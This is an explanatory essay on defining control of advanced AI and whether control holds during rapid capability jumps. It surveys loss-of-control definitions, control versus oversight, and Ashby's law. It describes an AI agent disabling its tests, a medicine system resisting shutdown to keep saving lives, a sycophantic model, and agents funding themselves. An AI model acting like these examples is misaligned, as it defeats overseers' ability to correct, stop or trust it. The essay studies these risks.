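# What control of an advanced AI system would require, and whether it holds during a rapid capability jump

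## Background: advanced AI, control and capability jumps

Control of an advanced AI system means that people can reliably direct, correct and stop it. Loss of control means that they no longer can. Most machines are straightforward to control. A factory line, for example, has a stop button, and the engineers who built it know roughly what each part does. AI is harder to control for two reasons. First, developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure in advance what it will do. Second, AI systems now help to build their own successors, so AI capability could at some point rise much faster than it has before. Whether people could keep control during such a rise has long been disputed.

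### How developers make an AI model

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that people write. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, contrasts present-day AI with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody wrote that feature. A present-day AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a "weight". A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). Instead, a training procedure feeds the network examples, scores its output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

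The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages in developing a model. In pre-training, the model processes text, images or sound for weeks or months and acquires broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they like and penalises the ones they don't. The result is a very large file of numbers that did well on the measures used in training. Amodei, quoting his colleague Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built".

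Developers write specifications for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models. These documents affect a model only through training, so the model may not behave as they describe, a limit acknowledged in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. In OpenAI's own tests, the rate of compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These averages don't show which kinds of failure occurred, and for control, disobeying an order to stop matters far more than using the wrong tone. The audit in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* is more detailed. It splits Anthropic's document into 205 separately testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and probes models for violations over many turns of hostile conversation.

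*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, reports that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. A model might behave worse than anything testers find. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's evaluations did not detect how much GPT-4o would flatter its users. The model went on to affirm some people in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, and OpenAI discovered the problem only after release. Problems with such systems are often discovered this way, so overseers (the people, and any AI systems working for them, who watch and correct an AI system) learn much of what they know by observation, which is slow.

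### Agents and superintelligence

A model by itself turns an input into an output. An agent is an AI system that makes plans and acts on them over many steps, with little or no human oversight. Developers build one by surrounding a model with "scaffolding", which is software that gives it a memory, a web browser, the use of a computer, and a loop in which it can plan, act and look at the result. Casper and Mindermann count creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents among the things an agent does. This matters a lot for control because an agent may have deleted a file or sent money before anyone reads the log, while a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it.

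Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. This excludes chess programs, which have beaten every human player for years but can do nothing else. To illustrate the gap, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Aguirre stresses that such systems might work hundreds of times faster than people and combine into very large groups, so it may be fairer to compare them with a company or a nation than with one clever person.

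There is no agreed test for when a system becomes superintelligent, and real systems tend to be far ahead of people at some tasks while failing at others. Aguirre treats intelligence (competence at mental tasks), generality (breadth) and autonomy (independence of action) as separate properties, and sees the danger in systems that have high levels of all three. A highly intelligent system that only answers questions poses a smaller problem for its overseers than an equally intelligent one that acts independently.

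### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The worry that machines might surpass their makers is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that machines able to learn would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would be a better designer than the people who made it, and so could produce a machine better than itself. That successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last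 invention people need ever make.

Chalmers, like many others, ends the quotation there. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes the rest of Good's sentence, which says that all this holds provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Control was therefore a condition of the argument from the beginning, though, rather oddly, Good expected the machine to supply the method. He believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he would not predict the design of later machines, which other machines would work out: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Anyone overseeing those later machines would also have to guess at the principles behind them.

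Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could see which premise they needed to deny. Its premises are that there will be AI of at least human level, that AI beyond the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. By "soon" he meant within decades, a deliberately cautious reading. Each premise holds only in the absence of "defeaters", his term for disasters, a lack of inclination, or active prevention, so the argument is compatible with people deciding not to go ahead. Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers make for faster designers, who then build faster computers sooner, and held that either could happen without the other.

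The weak point in the argument is the step from "ever more intelligent" to "far more intelligent". If each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as that predecessor improved on the one before, intelligence keeps rising forever, but the total gain never reaches twice the first improvement. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) presents evidence that research often slows in a similar way because the easy discoveries are made first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in much more labour and money while the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold.

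However, AI research might be able to increase its own labour force, which drug research cannot do. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one. A company that had just trained an automated researcher could therefore run many copies of it at once, day and night. Good's reasoning alone cannot settle whether the extra labour would outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems, which is an empirical question. Although Thorstad argues against sustained growth through several orders of magnitude, control could fail after much less growth. A burst of progress that ended after a year would refute the strong version of Good's thesis, but might still leave overseers too far behind to catch up.

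Recursive self-improvement is the cycle Good described, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly. It applies whether people do almost all the work or none of it, whether systems modify themselves or build a separate successor, and whether the cycle accelerates explosively or dies out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun. AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation on grids of numbers that makes up much of the work in neural networks. It also helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. The time each round takes, called the generation time, sets the pace that overseers would have to match.

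### Smooth growth, sudden leaps and surprise releases

A capability jump is a rise in AI capability, smooth or sudden, that is much faster than the preceding trend. Possible causes include recursive self-improvement and a new training method. People who argue about jumps often have different events in mind, and the differences between those events matter for control.

Growth can be very fast and still smooth. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, with no break in the curve. Each system is a modest advance on the last, so what overseers learned from the previous one probably still applies, if they had time to learn it. Smooth growth can also be slow. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a gradual ramp-up is more likely than a runaway,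 with AI becoming steadily more useful for AI research, which might give people a chance to intervene before systems became dangerous.

In a discontinuous leap, one system is far more capable than its predecessor, with no systems of intermediate capability between them. Hastings-Woodhouse describes such a leap as an explosion that starts at a discrete threshold, the point at which AI outperforms the best human engineers at improving AI. She adds that developers could cross this threshold without noticing. Extra time between systems helps little in this case, because studying the old system may teach overseers little about the new one. They have tuned their tests and safeguards to a range of behaviour, and the new system acts outside it.

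Some capability jumps are apparent only to outsiders. Developers can deploy a system internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about such systems. Suppose a company builds ten models, each somewhat better than the last, and releases only the first and the tenth. Its staff see steady progress, while a regulator, or a bank whose defences the tenth model can get through, sees a jump. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points to a related problem with recursive self-improvement: when capability jumps more between releases, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A surprise release need not involve an actual capability jump, since internal progress may have stayed on trend. Whether control survived can therefore depend on whether we mean the developer's control or everyone else's.

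### Control without alignment, and alignment without control

Alignment means that a system pursues what its developers or users intend. Control and alignment often occur together, and people use the terms loosely, but a system can have one without the other.

Operators can control an AI system even if it is misaligned. Suppose a coding agent has come to pursue passing its tests instead of writing software that works, and disables the tests whenever it can. Its operators know this, so they run it on a machine with no network connection, read every change before using it, and can cut the power. Under these controls, the agent might still be worth keeping.

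Suppose a system distributes medicines across a continent and pursues exactly what its developers wanted, to save as many patients as possible. It keeps copies of itself in hundreds of data centres and restores any copy that fails. Shutting down would cost lives, so it works around any order to do so. Nobody can stop it, which may do no harm while its developers' aims are right. It becomes a problem if the developers find a mistake in those aims or the people of the continent decide they want something else.

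It is clearer to treat the willingness to accept correction and shutdown, which researchers call corrigibility, as a separate property from alignment. Alignment could instead be defined so that a properly aligned system always stops when told to, because its developers intended that too. If their intentions include every later change of mind, the medicine system was never aligned and the example fails, but the definition of alignment then includes most of control. Aguirre argues that even if developers solved alignment, many of the risks would remain, including the concentration of power in the hands of whoever runs the systems.

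In practice, alignment and control support each other. Developers cannot yet verify alignment by testing, so they need control in case a system is misaligned. Confinement becomes harder as the system becomes more capable, and at some point it may work only if the system is not trying to get out. People can also lose control without a hostile machine. Casper and Mindermann include cases in which people passively cede control, handing over one decision after another until they have no practical way to take them back.

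### The question in two parts

Judging whether control would hold during a capability jump means asking what control requires and which of those requirements depend on time. The requirements are what overseers must be able to see, understand and do, and how the system must behave when they step in.

Some control measures clearly depend on how quickly AI systems develop. If a company's safety team takes six weeks to examine a new model, the delay is small when models are replaced once a year. When they are replaced every month, the team is reporting on a system the company no longer uses, and the replacement may already have helped design the next one. A physical power switch, by contrast, takes a second to throw, however quickly the system was developed. It could fail if the system were capable enough to copy itself elsewhere or persuade people not to use the switch, but that danger would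 exist even if the capability had taken fifty years to develop.

A rapid capability jump would make control harder because it would leave less time to respond and widen the gap in skill between the AI system and its overseers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that recursive self-improvement would probably accelerate AI capabilities more than it would accelerate safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond.

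## What counts as a controlled system and an uncontrolled one

Whether people keep control through a capability jump depends partly on what counts as control, and writers on AI set very different standards for it. Two people who expect the same events may disagree about whether control will fail soon or last for decades, for example if one thinks control requires understanding the system and the other requires only a working off switch.

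### Abilities that people must have

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre gives one of the most demanding definitions of control. He holds that "meaningful human control" requires five properties: comprehensibility (people can understand what the system is doing), goal modification (they can change what it pursues), behavioural boundaries (they can set limits that it keeps to), decision override (they can reverse a particular decision) and emergency shutdown (they can turn the whole system off). An AI system that runs a port would not meet this definition if the harbour master could stop it at any moment but could not work out why it had kept a ship waiting offshore for two days.

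By this standard, people already lack full control of large AI models, since nobody can fully explain why a model produces a given output. Aguirre argues that control of a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, but that conclusion depends partly on how demanding the standard is. It is fairly easy to believe that people could not understand a superintelligence, but harder to show that they could never switch one off.

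The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires less, since it leaves out understanding. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" still raises the standard considerably, because a shutdown command that works nine times in ten would presumably not be enough.

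Liu and Xu (2025) describe meaningful human control as a combination of human understanding, the ability to intervene, and a way to trace who is responsible for a decision. Responsibility seems better seen as a reason for people to use their control well than as a component of it, because an operator can stop a runaway system whether or not anyone can later establish who was at fault. Lawyers and armies still have good reason to care about who is responsible.

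Control can also be defined by the system's behaviour instead of the overseers' abilities. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) mathematically defines "shutdown instructability", a form of corrigibility, and proves that a system with this property shuts down when appropriate, leaves people their autonomy and avoids harming its user. Such definitions are more exact than a list of abilities, but overseers can use them to establish that they have control only if they can check that a real system has the property.

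### Control and oversight

The AI Act and many other rules call for "human oversight" of AI, but it is often unclear whether this means the power to prevent something or only to review it afterwards. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight by timing and level. Control is operational, takes place before or during a system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people a reason to do better. For example, a spending limit built into a purchasing agent is control, while a monthly audit of the agent's receipts is oversight, because it happens after the money has been spent.

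Some oversight aims at prevention, and that kind depends on control. For example, software might flag an unusual payment and alert a member of staff. Manheim and Homewood class the alert as oversight, but it prevents nothing unless somebody can then block the payment.

A system can be controlled without anyone watching it. The automation in a fuel injector pump runs too fast for human oversight, and engineers make it safe by setting its limits in advance. They can do this because they know how the pump works and what conditions it will operate in. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a general-purpose agent might do, so a person has to judge its actions as they happen. Manheim and Homewood warn that this person may be there only to meet a formal requirement, in a process that was not designed to take their judgement into account.

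Manheim and Homewood also show that whether a person oversees a system or is part of its control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Take an automated production line with an inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector oversees it from outside. If the system includes the inspector, it has a human in the loop, and rejecting a faulty product is part of how it controls its own output. Manheim and Homewood don't think there is a single correct boundary, but they want whoever runs the factory to state which one they have chosen.

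Casper and Mindermann define control differently. In their glossary, it means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop, so that it behaves as desired. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would therefore be part of development, not control. Under Manheim and Homewood's definition, the same training is control because it limits the model's output in advance. So a company that claims to have "control measures" may have someone monitoring its model who can intervene, or may only have trained the model carefully. The difference matters in a capability jump because limits trained into a model don't rely on anyone reacting quickly, though like other safeguards they may not suit the next model.

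### How freely a system interprets its orders

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy approaches control through the orders people give. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people could control an AI system as capable as themselves or more so, and distinguishes four types of control. Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI* gives his example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

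- **Explicit control:** the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes the order literally.
- **Implicit control:** the car applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- **Intention-based control:** the car works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated control:** the car does not wait for an order, and acts on its own view of what the passenger would approve of.

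Yampolskiy calls the intention-based type "aligned control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) renames it because readers might confuse "aligned control" with alignment in general.

Each step down the list makes the car less likely to follow a stupid order from the passenger but more likely to do something the passenger did not order. This is why Yampolskiy thinks developers must trade safety against control. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* argues that delegated control provides no control at all. In practice, it amounts to trusting the system.

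The same essay uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. If someone orders a system to disobey, obeying the order means disobeying it and disobeying means obeying it, so the system cannot follow the order whatever it does. The essay compares such orders with Gödel's unprovable sentence in mathematics, and distinguishes them from merely impossible ones, such as an order to draw a four-sided triangle. The paradox proves that no system can follow every order that can be put into words. This is a weak result, because a ship's crew could not follow the order either, and captains still command ships. Overseers need a system to follow a fairly short list of orders, above all the order to stop, and the paradox does not apply to those.

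Uuk and colleagues base their definition of loss of control on the two middle types. They say control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Requiring prediction as well as steering makes this definition stricter than it looks. A rider can turn a horse without predicting its every step, and people could probably steer an AI system whose individual actions often surprised them. Surprise becomes a problem when people cannot undo the unforeseen action.

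### Limiting a system's options or shaping its motives

People can keep an AI system from doing harm by making the harm impossible or by making the system unwilling to do it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these "option control" and "motivation control". His *Option control* applies the distinction to superintelligence, where developers can try to shape the system's options or its motives. It is part of a series that he has since largely replaced with a newer one.

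Cutting off a coding agent's network connection is option control, because the agent then cannot send the code anywhere, whatever its goals. Training an agent so that it would not send the code even if it could is motivation control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommend that governments concentrate on a system's options for now, because researchers understand little about how its capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They suggest anyone deploying a system ask how critical the setting is, which tools and resources the system needs, and what it has permission to do with them.

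Carlsmith's distinction describes two ways of keeping a system safe, but neither guarantees that people can direct, correct and stop it. Developers might shape a system's motives so well that it never does harm, yet leave nobody able to change its course. With option control, people have to think of an option before they can remove it, which gets harder when the system is better than they are at thinking of options. If a capability jump produces such a system, the old restrictions will block only the routes that people had thought of, and the system may find others.

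### Control as setting and reaching goals

All of these definitions concern control over an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think this misses what people care about. They define a goal as a state of the world, or a set of states, that somebody wants. In their view, people are in control when they can choose and reliably reach goals that are "plausibly attainable" but would not come about by themselves. They give the example of a farmer who brings in a great harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook.

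Each qualification excludes some cases. Failing to travel faster than light is not a loss of control, because nobody can plausibly do it. A lottery winner reaches a goal but not reliably, so winning is not control either. People want the sun to rise every morning, and it does, but they do not control it because it would rise whatever they did. Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to be settled case by case, because a standard that suits a computer network, such as working 95% of the time, does not help in judging whether a government's policies are popular.

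Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI. Every system might be doing exactly what its user told it to, and the courts would still be less able to reach sound verdicts. People can also remain in control without being able to command AI systems at all, provided they still get what they set out to get. Chin and colleagues name four conditions for this kind of control, one of which is a working control loop.

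The definition is broad enough that a drought that ruins a harvest counts as a loss of control, and it therefore does not identify anything specific to AI. People who gradually came to want only what their AI systems supplied would also seem to count as being in control, because they would always reach their goals. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by treating the replacement of productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure, but then somebody has to decide which goals are productive.

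### When control counts as lost

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people must be unable to regain it. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company that could not shut down a model on Monday but regained the ability on Thursday would have lost control for three days. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In 2025, Stix and colleagues described this as a serious difference between the two definitions with the broadest expert backing.

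The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", so a loss that people could reverse now counts if reversing it would be extremely costly. Casper and Mindermann, writing a few months later, kept the older wording. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It also stresses that a permanent loss need not mean extinction, since people might survive indefinitely in a world where they no longer mattered much.

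Nobody can tell at the start of an incident whether control will prove recoverable, yet that is when responders need to know what they are dealing with. In a capability jump, the difficulty of regaining control could also change from week to week. A system that engineers could have contained with a day's work in March might be beyond them by May. If "loss of control" meant only irreversible loss, responders would apply the term after the best time to act. Aviation uses it for an aircraft that departs from its intended flight path, which pilots may be able to correct. There are still good reasons to reserve the term for the worst cases, since a label that covers every misbehaving chatbot is of little use to a government planning for catastrophe.

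A second disagreement is about how control is lost. In an active loss, AI systems evade or oppose human control, either because someone designed them to or because they developed the behaviour unintentionally. In a passive loss, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or need to keep up with competitors, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for them to take back. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report restricts its chapter on loss of control to the active kind, which it says requires AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Passive loss does not require that tendency, because a docile system could be so useful that people stopped checking it.

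Casper and Mindermann include both kinds. They also include a route that fits neither very well, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. They report that existing agents have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to fund their own operation.

Some definitions are far broader. A bill introduced by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, or beyond the scope they intended. Read literally, that covers an agent that books the wrong train. Stix and colleagues propose sorting the whole range by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

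- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. An agent that wipes a company's customer records would probably belong here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as the extinction of humanity.

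Stix and colleagues placed the boundaries by plotting twelve scenarios from the literature on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, using economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. They based the line between deviation and bounded loss on the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. They say that none of these lines is exact.

Their scheme is useful for deciding which incidents deserve a government's attention, but it measures harm more than control, so a chemical leak could score as highly as a loss of control. It is also a poor fit for a loss of control that is permanent but mild, such as a system that nobody can ever switch off but that has so far caused no harm.

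### Four cases that divide the definitions

Four invented cases bring out the differences:

1. **The obedient mystery.** A city's AI system schedules its electricity supply. It follows every order, including orders to stop, and the lights stay on. No engineer can explain its schedules.
2. **The benevolent system.** This is the continent-wide medicine system again, which saves a great many lives but works around every attempt to override it or shut it down.
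3. **The idle off switch.** A bank's AI system writes its security software. The off switch works instantly and staff read every line of code, but some of the code contains weaknesses too subtle for them to recognise.
4. **The drifting economy.** Companies let AI systems decide whom to hire, what to charge and where to invest. Each company can correct or stop its own system. The government can no longer influence wages or employment, whatever it tries.

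None of the writers has ruled on these cases, so the entries below apply their wording. "Yes" means that people have control.

| Definition | Obedient mystery | Benevolent system | Idle off switch | Drifting economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: five properties | No | No | No | Yes, of each system |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*: direct, modify, shut down | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, of each system |
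| Manheim and Homewood: preventing failures before or during operation | Yes, within preset limits | Only through limits set in advance | No | Depends on the boundary drawn |
| Yampolskiy: four types | Yes, explicit or implicit | No, delegated | Yes, explicit | Yes, of each system |
| Chin and colleagues: setting and reaching goals | Yes | Only while people's choices affect the result | No | No |
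| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: active loss, very costly or impossible to reverse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, passive loss is left out |
| Casper and Mindermann: monitoring and intervening; active or passive loss | Yes | No | No | No, if there is no way back |
| Stix and colleagues: degrees of harm | No loss to classify | No loss until it does harm | Depends on the damage | Outside their scope |

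The electricity system passes nearly every test, and most people would probably be content to live in that city. Their contentment depends on failures being easy to see. If the schedules went wrong, the lights would go out and someone would step in. If failures were hidden, the city would be in the same position as the bank. Manheim and Homewood make understanding a requirement of oversight because an overseer who does not understand a system cannot detect its failures.

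The bank still has all its formal powers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies this type of failure using a safety engineering method that looks for ways a controller could take a harmful action or fail to take a necessary one. The analysis produced about 250 detailed scenarios, which were condensed into roughly 30. In one, the controller observes the system's behaviour accurately, but the harm doesn't fit the controller's idea of a threat. In another, a past failure makes the controller overcorrect and make new errors. For example, after one bad breach, the bank's staff might shut the system down every time it wrote something unfamiliar. Any definition that counts the bank as in control must treat the off switch as valuable even if nobody knows when to press it, which is hard to defend.

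Under most of the definitions, people don't control the medicine system, but they disagree about how much that matters. *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* argues that tools for control will probably be useless once AI systems far surpass people, and that people may then have to accept a world of aligned systems over which they have "no real control". *What Success Might Look Like* goes further and describes such a world as a success. In its scenario, people can no longer force AI to do anything "off-script", but a global institution manages the risks and nobody is planning a war. Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable. Their view assumes the broader definition of alignment, under which a system also accepts its developers' later changes of mind.

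Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people who want medicines and get them are not in control of the deliveries if the system would deliver the medicines whatever anyone decided. They would have no more control over the deliveries than they have over the sunrise.

Every definition that looks only at single systems misses the problem in the drifting economy. Casper and Mindermann's definition would cover it, because it includes gradual changes in which AI systems acquire economic, cultural and governmental influence. Governments have deliberately, if clumsily, raised employment and lowered inflation. A government that could once do this and now cannot has lost a real ability, even though every company still has a working off switch. This counts against the objection that nobody can lose control of an economy because nobody ever steered one. Chin and colleagues discuss a similar view from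 the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who think outsiders can disturb a social system but cannot command it.

### Degrees of control, and whose control it is

*Signals in the Noise* argues that loss of control varies by degree, in both severity and duration, whereas older writing on AI safety mostly treated a sufficiently capable system as either under human control or not. The paper quotes a policy practitioner who complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum" of events. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply the same idea to warnings, grading them from 0 to 5.

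The cases support treating control as a matter of degree. People can usually stop more than they can correct, and correct more than they can understand, and each of these abilities has some chance of failing. The older view is still partly right, because a system able to defeat every attempt to regain control would leave people with no useful degree of it. Control may well decrease gradually over most of the scale and then be lost at a threshold at the far end.

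A capability jump would probably reduce people's ability to understand an AI system before it reduced their ability to override one, because understanding a new model takes researchers months or years. Overriding a decision requires someone to notice that it was bad, which people could keep doing for a while, at least for obvious mistakes. The time it takes to switch a system off would not change. People applying Aguirre's standard could therefore declare control lost well before people applying the EU's, even if both had the facts right.

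Chin and colleagues also insist on specifying who is in control and at what level, since losing control of a detail need not mean losing control of the larger goal. For example, a company whose delivery software picks strange routes still controls its business if the parcels arrive. Uuk and colleagues judge control from the developer's point of view, so a model that reliably helps its developer deceive the public counts as controlled. *Beyond Control* argues that AI remains subject to control and that the real danger comes from those who exercise that control for purposes that may not serve the public.

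The interests of the people affected can conflict. A developer might be able to switch off its newest model within a second, and so keep control in the most literal sense. But a hospital abroad that relies on the model cannot correct the model's mistakes or keep it running after the developer switches it off.

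## What control requires of the overseers

Overseers can lose control of an AI system even if it does nothing to resist them, because they may miss a fault or argue about it until the damage is done. Chin and colleagues give four conditions that anyone must meet to be in control. They must be able to set and reset goals. They need a working control loop (a repeating cycle of observing, deciding and intervening). They need requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to match what can go wrong. The people and systems working for them must also have compatible goals. These conditions apply to the pursuit of any goal. One example is a hypothetical company that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), rents it to other businesses as an agent, and wants to be able to direct, correct and stop it.

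### Setting goals and changing them

Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels, from broad strategic goals down to tactical and operational ones. The company's strategic goal might be to sell AI for decades without causing a disaster, its tactical goal to release a new model in spring, and its operational goal to finish testing by 1 March. If the tests reveal a serious fault on 27 February, the company may have to give up the date to protect the strategic goal. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can save most of his holiday by booking a later flight, but he may lose all of it if he refuses to change his plans.

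A company can lose this flexibility without anyone taking it away. A board split evenly over whether to withdraw a model cannot set a goal on that question, though it may still be able to approve a budget. A company that has promised the model to its largest customers may have the formal right to postpone the release but be unable to do so in practice. Goals can also drift. Chin and colleagues mention research communities that first tried to publish good research and later came to maximise the number of papers. A safety team could similarly shift from looking for faults to clearing models for release.

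The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how a lower goal can displace a higher one. Engineers had correctly identified the risk that a rubber seal would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers, under pressure to fly 24 missions a year, launched on a cold morning anyway. Chin and colleagues point out that one could blame the conflict between launching quickly and launching safely as much as the seal, since NASA could have fixed the seal if it had been willing to wait.

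### A working control loop

Once the company has a goal, it must find out how the model is behaving, decide what to do and do it. Chin and colleagues call these three steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. The company must then check the model's behavior again, because the intervention may have failed or caused a new problem.

Sensing is always partial, and the gaps may follow a pattern. A bus company that plans routes from its timetable app's data will overlook older passengers who don't use the app. An AI company that relies on users to report bad answers will hear little from people who didn't realise the answer they got was bad. Even good data can be useless if it is misinterpreted. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

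Decisions can fail through paralysis, when there are too many options and too little time, or through rigidity, when people stick to a plan after the facts have changed. They can also create feedback loops that amplify errors. If the company corrects its model using ratings from users whom the model has learned to flatter, each correction could make the flattery worse.

The right intervention can still come too late or in the wrong place. France's Maginot Line was a sophisticated defence, but Germany went round it through Belgium. Similarly, the AI company might fix a fault in its own app while most customers use the model through other software that lacks the fix.

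### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A control loop can work as designed and still have no response that fits the problem. A thermostat may register the cold immediately, but a weak heater won't keep the house warm in a blizzard. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), turned this observation into a mathematical law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

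He presents it as a game between D, the source of disturbances, and R, the regulator, which tries to control the outcome. D chooses a row of a table. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. In one of his examples, each player has three moves:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R can always get *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R loses column γ, it can no longer get *a* when D plays 3. If R has only one column left, D alone decides the outcome.

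Ashby's simple form of the law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different results. Each outcome then appears at most once per column, so it can cover at most as many rows as there are columns. It follows that

$$\text{distinct outcomes} \geq \frac{\text{kinds of disturbance}}{\text{available responses}}$$

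Suppose the company's staff face 100 kinds of trouble with their model and have 20 responses, such as retraining it, removing a feature or suspending a customer. However well they choose, the troubles will lead to at least 100/20 = 5 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the staff can achieve it for at most 20 of the 100 kinds of trouble.

The company could reduce the minimum number of outcomes to one by raising its number of responses to 100 or by cutting the kinds of trouble to 20. Neither change guarantees success, because the law gives only a lower limit. Twenty badly chosen responses to 20 kinds of trouble could still leave 20 outcomes, and even a single outcome could be bad.

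Ashby also writes the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. If V<sub>D</sub>, V<sub>R</sub> and V<sub>O</sub> are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then V<sub>O</sub> is at least V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>. In base 2, the company's figures give a minimum V<sub>O</sub> of about 6.64 − 4.32 = 2.32, the logarithm of 5.

The assumption that no outcome repeats within a column often fails in practice, which helps the overseers. In an exercise from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two of these to please any of the guests, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B. If an outcome can appear up to *k*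 times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to the number of disturbances divided by *k* times the number of responses. With *k* = 5, the company's 20 responses could be enough for all 100 kinds of trouble.

Ashby's law doesn't rule out people stopping a system more complicated than they are, because a working off switch stops the system whatever the trouble was. The law does imply that it is hard to keep such a system running and have it do only what people want.

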